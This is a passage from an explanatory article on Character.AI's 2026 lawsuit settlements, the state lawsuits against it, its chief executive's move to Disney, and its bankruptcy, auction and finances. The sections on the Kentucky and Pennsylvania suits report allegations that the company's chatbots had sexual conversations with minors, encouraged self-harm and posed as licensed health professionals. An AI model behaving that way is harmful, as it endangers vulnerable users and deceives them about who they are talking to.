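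Anand's support for legislation partly answers the point about voluntary restrictions. He welcomed Hawley's bill and said "This has to be regulated", since teenagers might otherwise move to less careful services. A national ban would also have stopped competitors from picking up the users he had turned away, so it would have served the company's interests as well as his stated principles. In 2026 he said Apple's and Google's app stores should be the first line of defence in checking ages. This could work better than having every app run its own checks, but it would also relieve Character.AI of some of the burden.

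### The settlements and the state lawsuits

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreements as "in principle". *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. The terms were not immediately available. About a week later the company and the families' lawyers said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on young people's safety, ABC 17 News reported.

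Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the product was defective or had contributed to the children's deaths. The settlements don't prove either, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The settlements also meant the families' lawyers would not question Anand or anyone else in open court.

Kentucky sued the next day, in the first state lawsuit over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, accused the company and its founders of unfair and deceptive business practices. He alleged that the chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with minors and encouraged self-harm while the company marketed the service as safe for them, according to Mountain Top Media's *Kentucky sues AI chatbot maker*. Coleman's office linked the service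 to at least two deaths, Setzer's and that of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, according to LEX 18.

The ban on open-ended chat was already in force in the United States by then. It could reduce the risk of new harm, but Kentucky was also suing over what the company had done and said before. According to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), the complaint alleged that chatbots had posed as mental health professionals, a charge unrelated to age.

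Pennsylvania filed a lawsuit in May 2026 centred on a similar charge, that Character.AI's chatbots had engaged in the unlawful practice of medicine. The company declined to discuss the case, but told themediabrain that its characters were fictional and that every chat carried a prominent disclaimer. It said it also warned users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

Anand had given WIRED the same defence the previous August. It is stronger here than it was for children's attachments, because an adult who reads the warning at least learns that no doctor is present. But a character that claims to hold a licence contradicts that warning. CNN had described such a character in Anand's first weeks as chief executive, ten months before Pennsylvania sued.

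## The move to Disney and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

By the time Pennsylvania sued, Character.AI had been looking for a buyer or new investors for about nine months. It hired an investment bank in August 2025, and the bank approached about 28 parties. Only one made a proposal, which the company decided it could not act on. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, takes this account from a sworn declaration by Adam Dunayer of Houlihan Lokey, the investment bank that took over the search in September 2026.

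In 2025, the year before it made a deal, Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop using Disney's copyrighted characters without permission, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Disney objected to the unlicensed use of its characters, but it could still want the technology for itself.

### The agreement of 18 September 2026

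Disney and Character.AI signed a non-disclosure agreement on 19 August 2026. On 18 September they signed a binding term sheet and an agreement under which Disney got a period of exclusive negotiation and paid part of the price in advance. They announced Anand's move the same day. In *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom*, Character.AI told users that he expected some of its technical staff to join him and that the app was "still live and online", but did not mention the agreement.

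The term sheet became public in October, when the company filed it in court. Disney wanted up to six "key employees", including the chief executive, to accept its offers within ten days. It would also make offers to at least 60 others. Rijo (2026), in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*, reports that Disney expected to pay about 65 people some $60 million a year, an average of $923,000 each. It set aside another $30 million for those who stayed one or two years. Disney put the three-year cost at about $180 million, but three years of pay at $60 million would come to that without the retention money, so it may have expected some people to leave.

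None of the $180 million would go to Character.AI or its creditors. The average is also a poor guide to Anand's own pay, since a chief executive and a junior engineer would earn very different amounts.

Of the 86 full-time employees Character.AI had at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs at Disney, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). By mid-October the company had 18 people left on the payroll, six of them on the safety team, and expected only eight to stay through the bankruptcy. Like Disney, Google had hired Character.AI's leaders and licensed its technology just over two years earlier, but it took only roughly a quarter of the staff.

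### Anand's job at Disney

Anand started on 2 October as Disney's senior executive vice president and chief technology officer. He is the first person to hold the post, which Disney may have created for him. He oversees enterprise technology (internal company systems), infrastructure, data and AI platforms, product and engineering, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Disney Taps AI Vet Karandeep Anand as Chief Technology Officer*. He reports to Josh D'Amaro, who became Disney's chief executive in March 2026.

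Disney's business divisions have their own technology teams, and Anand is supposed to work across them to modernise how the company builds its software. According to Mr. Daps, D'Amaro wants Disney to have a closer direct relationship with its fans, centred on the streaming service Disney+. He praised Anand's "sharp instincts for what fans actually want". That focus on fans suits a product executive, but the job is broader than most of Anand's earlier ones. His experience of infrastructure comes mainly from Azure and his first months at Facebook, more than a decade ago.

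### The bankruptcy filing and Disney's bid

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. The company wanted a sale. It had $59.4 million in the bank, enough to cover about seven months of losses. But it also had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and hardly anyone left to run the service.

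Disney made the stalking-horse bid, the first agreed offer in a bankruptcy sale, which sets the minimum for other bidders. It offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to the technology, which Character.AI remained free to sell or license to others. The licence covered nine patents and the code for training the models, keeping them safe and serving them to users. It did not cover the app, the brand, the finished models, or users' data and chats.

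Disney had already hired most of the people who knew how to use the code it was bidding to license, and it estimated that it would spend nine times as much on them as on the licence. The A.V. Club's headline, *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company*, is fair if one considers only the licence.

### Why the filing calls the former chief executive an insider

Colin Adams succeeded Anand as chief executive. He is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the firm Character.AI proposed as its financial adviser in the bankruptcy. In a sworn declaration about the company's business and collapse, filed on 13 October, Adams wrote that Disney had hired "the Debtor's chief executive officer up front and prior to the Petition Date", meaning before the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. He didn't name the executive, but the description fits only Anand.

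Rijo reports that the declaration describes this person as an insider, which in bankruptcy law means someone with a close legal tie to the bankrupt company, such as an officer or director. Anand had been the company's most senior officer, so the term refers to his position and does not imply wrongdoing. Judges tend to look more closely at transactions that benefit insiders, because insiders may have been able to shape the terms.

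Anand had a potential conflict of interest, because he was running Character.AI while it negotiated with Disney, his future employer, and his own hiring was part of the deal. As a safeguard, a committee of independent directors considered Disney's proposal alongside one from another party. According to Dunayer, the directors looked at whether each deal was likely to go through and whether the platform could operate safely afterwards. It is unclear what part Anand took in the negotiations.

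### The states' objections to the Disney deal

State attorneys general raised the main objections. Pennsylvania and Kentucky also had a financial interest, since they were on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors. On 23 October, 31 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject or rewrite the rules for the auction. Eight more states joined five days later.

Their first complaint was that the minimum rival bid for the licence, $21.7 million, was too high. Rijo (2026), in *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*, explains why the states thought anything above about $15.2 million would be better for creditors. Disney had paid $7.5 million before the bankruptcy, and Character.AI would keep $5.5 million of it whoever won, so a Disney win would bring in only another $14.5 million. If Disney lost, Character.AI would owe it a $700,000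 fee, so a rival would have to bid more than $15.2 million to leave creditors better off. The arithmetic is right, and the rule could have deterred a bidder who valued the licence at, say, $18 million.

The second complaint concerned Anand more directly. Before the filing, Character.AI had granted legal releases to Disney and to its former chief executive, promising not to pursue claims against them. The states worried that the court would indirectly approve these releases by approving the sale. The releases could matter to creditors because money that a bankrupt company recovers from a lawsuit can go towards paying them.

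The states asked the court not to "bless" the company's pre-bankruptcy decisions as part of the auction rules, but said they were not asking it to "unwind" those decisions. They wanted to keep the question open, which doesn't imply that Anand or Disney did anything wrong.

The company responded by filing a new notice to creditors on 30 October. The original had hardly mentioned what Disney would get besides the assets. *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new version listed ten protections for Disney. One was a release of the company's claims against Disney and the staff it had hired, going back to "the beginning of time".

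The court approved auction rules on 4 November that gave bidders until 24 November, four days longer than the company had proposed. The company also published the notice on its blog, as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The states had asked for a notice in plain language, but few users could have understood this one. It did disclose that the company would seek approval of the releases if Disney won.

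### The auction

In October the company expected to shut the app down unless someone offered to keep it running. On 16 November Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC agreed to buy the platform for $10 million, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). This offer set the minimum price for the app, as Disney's bid had for the licence.

It also provoked another round of objections, with more than 40 attorneys general opposing the transfer of users' private chats. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a release from the Oregon Department of Justice, Duncan (2026) quotes the state's attorney general as saying that children had used the app to talk about self-harm and suicide. Rayfield complained that nothing would stop a buyer from reselling those conversations.

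Character.AI announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Section 363 is the provision of bankruptcy law that governs such sales. Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million, more than three times its first offer. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million, together with some of Character.AI's legal claims, which the announcement doesn't specify. Both bids could succeed because Disney's licence was non-exclusive.

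*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash and that the buyer, formed in November, belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, would take the buyer's place if the sale fell through. The platform sale and the Disney licence still needed court approval, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around the end of the month.

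In the announcement, the company also responded to the states, saying that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. It would not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. That is a real concession, although it can only protect children whom the company has identified as children. The company assured adults that the buyer was committed to its privacy standards.

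### What the declaration shows about costs and revenue

Adams's declaration is the best available account of the company's finances. He gave it under oath, though he was also trying to persuade a judge that the company needed a quick sale. Bot Mutiny gives his figures for compute:

| Period | Compute spending | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | $13.8 million |
| 2025 | – | $10 million |
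| January to August 2026 | $56.1 million | about $7.0 million |

The monthly bill fell by 28% in 2025 and by another 30% in 2026, to about half its 2024 level. The second reduction happened largely under Anand. Adams attributed the savings to cheaper processors for running the models, the use of open-weight models and a smaller staff. Some of the saving on compute may have come from a fall in users, since the company paid to generate every reply.

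Revenue rose at the same time. Monthly subscription revenue grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Monthly advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, entirely while Anand was in charge. Together they came to $5.3 million that August, the last full month before the company announced his departure.

Even so, the company was losing $8–9 million a month. August's revenue would have covered only about three quarters of an average month's compute in 2026, and salaries and benefits cost another $2.5 million a month. Adding the August loss to August's revenue gives total costs of about $14 million, so roughly $4–5 million went on everything else, including lawyers and marketing. Even if Anand had cut all of these other costs, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month. This is a rough estimate because it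 compares eight-month averages with a single month, but the gap is too big to be due to the method alone.

### Whether Character.AI grew under Anand

When Disney hired Anand, Mr. Daps wrote on a Disney fan site that Character.AI had seen "explosive growth" under him and had built one of the most engaged audiences in consumer AI. The word "explosive" can be defended for advertising revenue, which grew fivefold in 13 months from a small base, but is much harder to defend for user growth.

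Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put the number at over 20 million in January 2026, and Adams put it at about 12 million in October. If these figures are accurate, the number fell by about 40%.

The figures are only roughly comparable. All three count the people who used the service in a month, but none comes with a definition of an active user, and Adams didn't date his. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general were still citing more than 20 million on 14 October, the day after Adams's declaration. They relied partly on Kentucky's complaint, so theirs may be the older number. Larger figures in the case, such as 21.6 million American accounts and 163 million current and past users, include people who had stopped using the service, so they can't be compared with monthly users.

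A different definition could explain part of the fall. The end of open-ended chat for under-18s could explain more, but minors made up only about 10% of known users, or 2 million people. Children who had registered as adults and adults who disliked the age checks would add to the losses. Only a very unusual way of counting could turn these figures into growth, let alone explosive growth.

The claim about engagement has better support. Adams reported that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service, compared with the 70 to 80 minutes that TIME had reported in November 2025. But the average also rises when casual users leave and devoted ones stay. Critics who thought the product was too hard to put down would see two hours a day as evidence for their view.

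### Why the company failed

Adams blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In its court papers, Character.AI listed high costs first, then potential legal liabilities and dealings with regulators.

The best support for the legal explanation is Dunayer's evidence that potential buyers told the company and its first bank they were impressed by the product and its users, but that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. Some may have cited the lawsuits because it was more polite than citing the losses. The auction gives Dunayer's account some support. A bankruptcy court can let a buyer take assets free of most claims against the seller, and at least two bidders wanted the platform on those terms.

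Bidders showed little interest in the company. The winning bid was about 3% of its $1 billion valuation in 2023. Most of the staff had left before the auction, which must have lowered the price, but a business with good prospects and only a legal problem should still have fetched more. Insurers had also reimbursed the company for some of its settlements, so the cases directly cost it less than the settlement amounts.

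Koebler emphasises the cost of running the models and writes that the business was "wildly unsustainable" even without the lawsuits. The figures for 2026 support this. I would not go as far as his headline, which generalises about AI from one company.

Character.AI's monthly revenue had grown almost ninefold since January 2024 while its compute bill halved, so it was at least moving towards covering its costs. Other AI companies also lose money and survive by raising more, as Koebler acknowledges, but Character.AI couldn't. The cost of compute created the losses, and the lawsuits helped to scare off investors who might have covered them.

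Koebler also argues that Character.AI made its product worse to save money, which he calls "enshittifying" (slang for degrading a service to get more money out of it), and that this failed to rescue the company. That is easier to defend than the claim that it caused the bankruptcy. Users did complain about the newer models, and the number of users apparently fell. But by August 2026 subscriptions and advertising were both bringing in more money than when they started, and the remaining users were spending longer on the app. A worse product may have limited the company's future growth, but the age restrictions arrived in the same period and would have driven users away too. Adams also wrote in the declaration that many employees quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".
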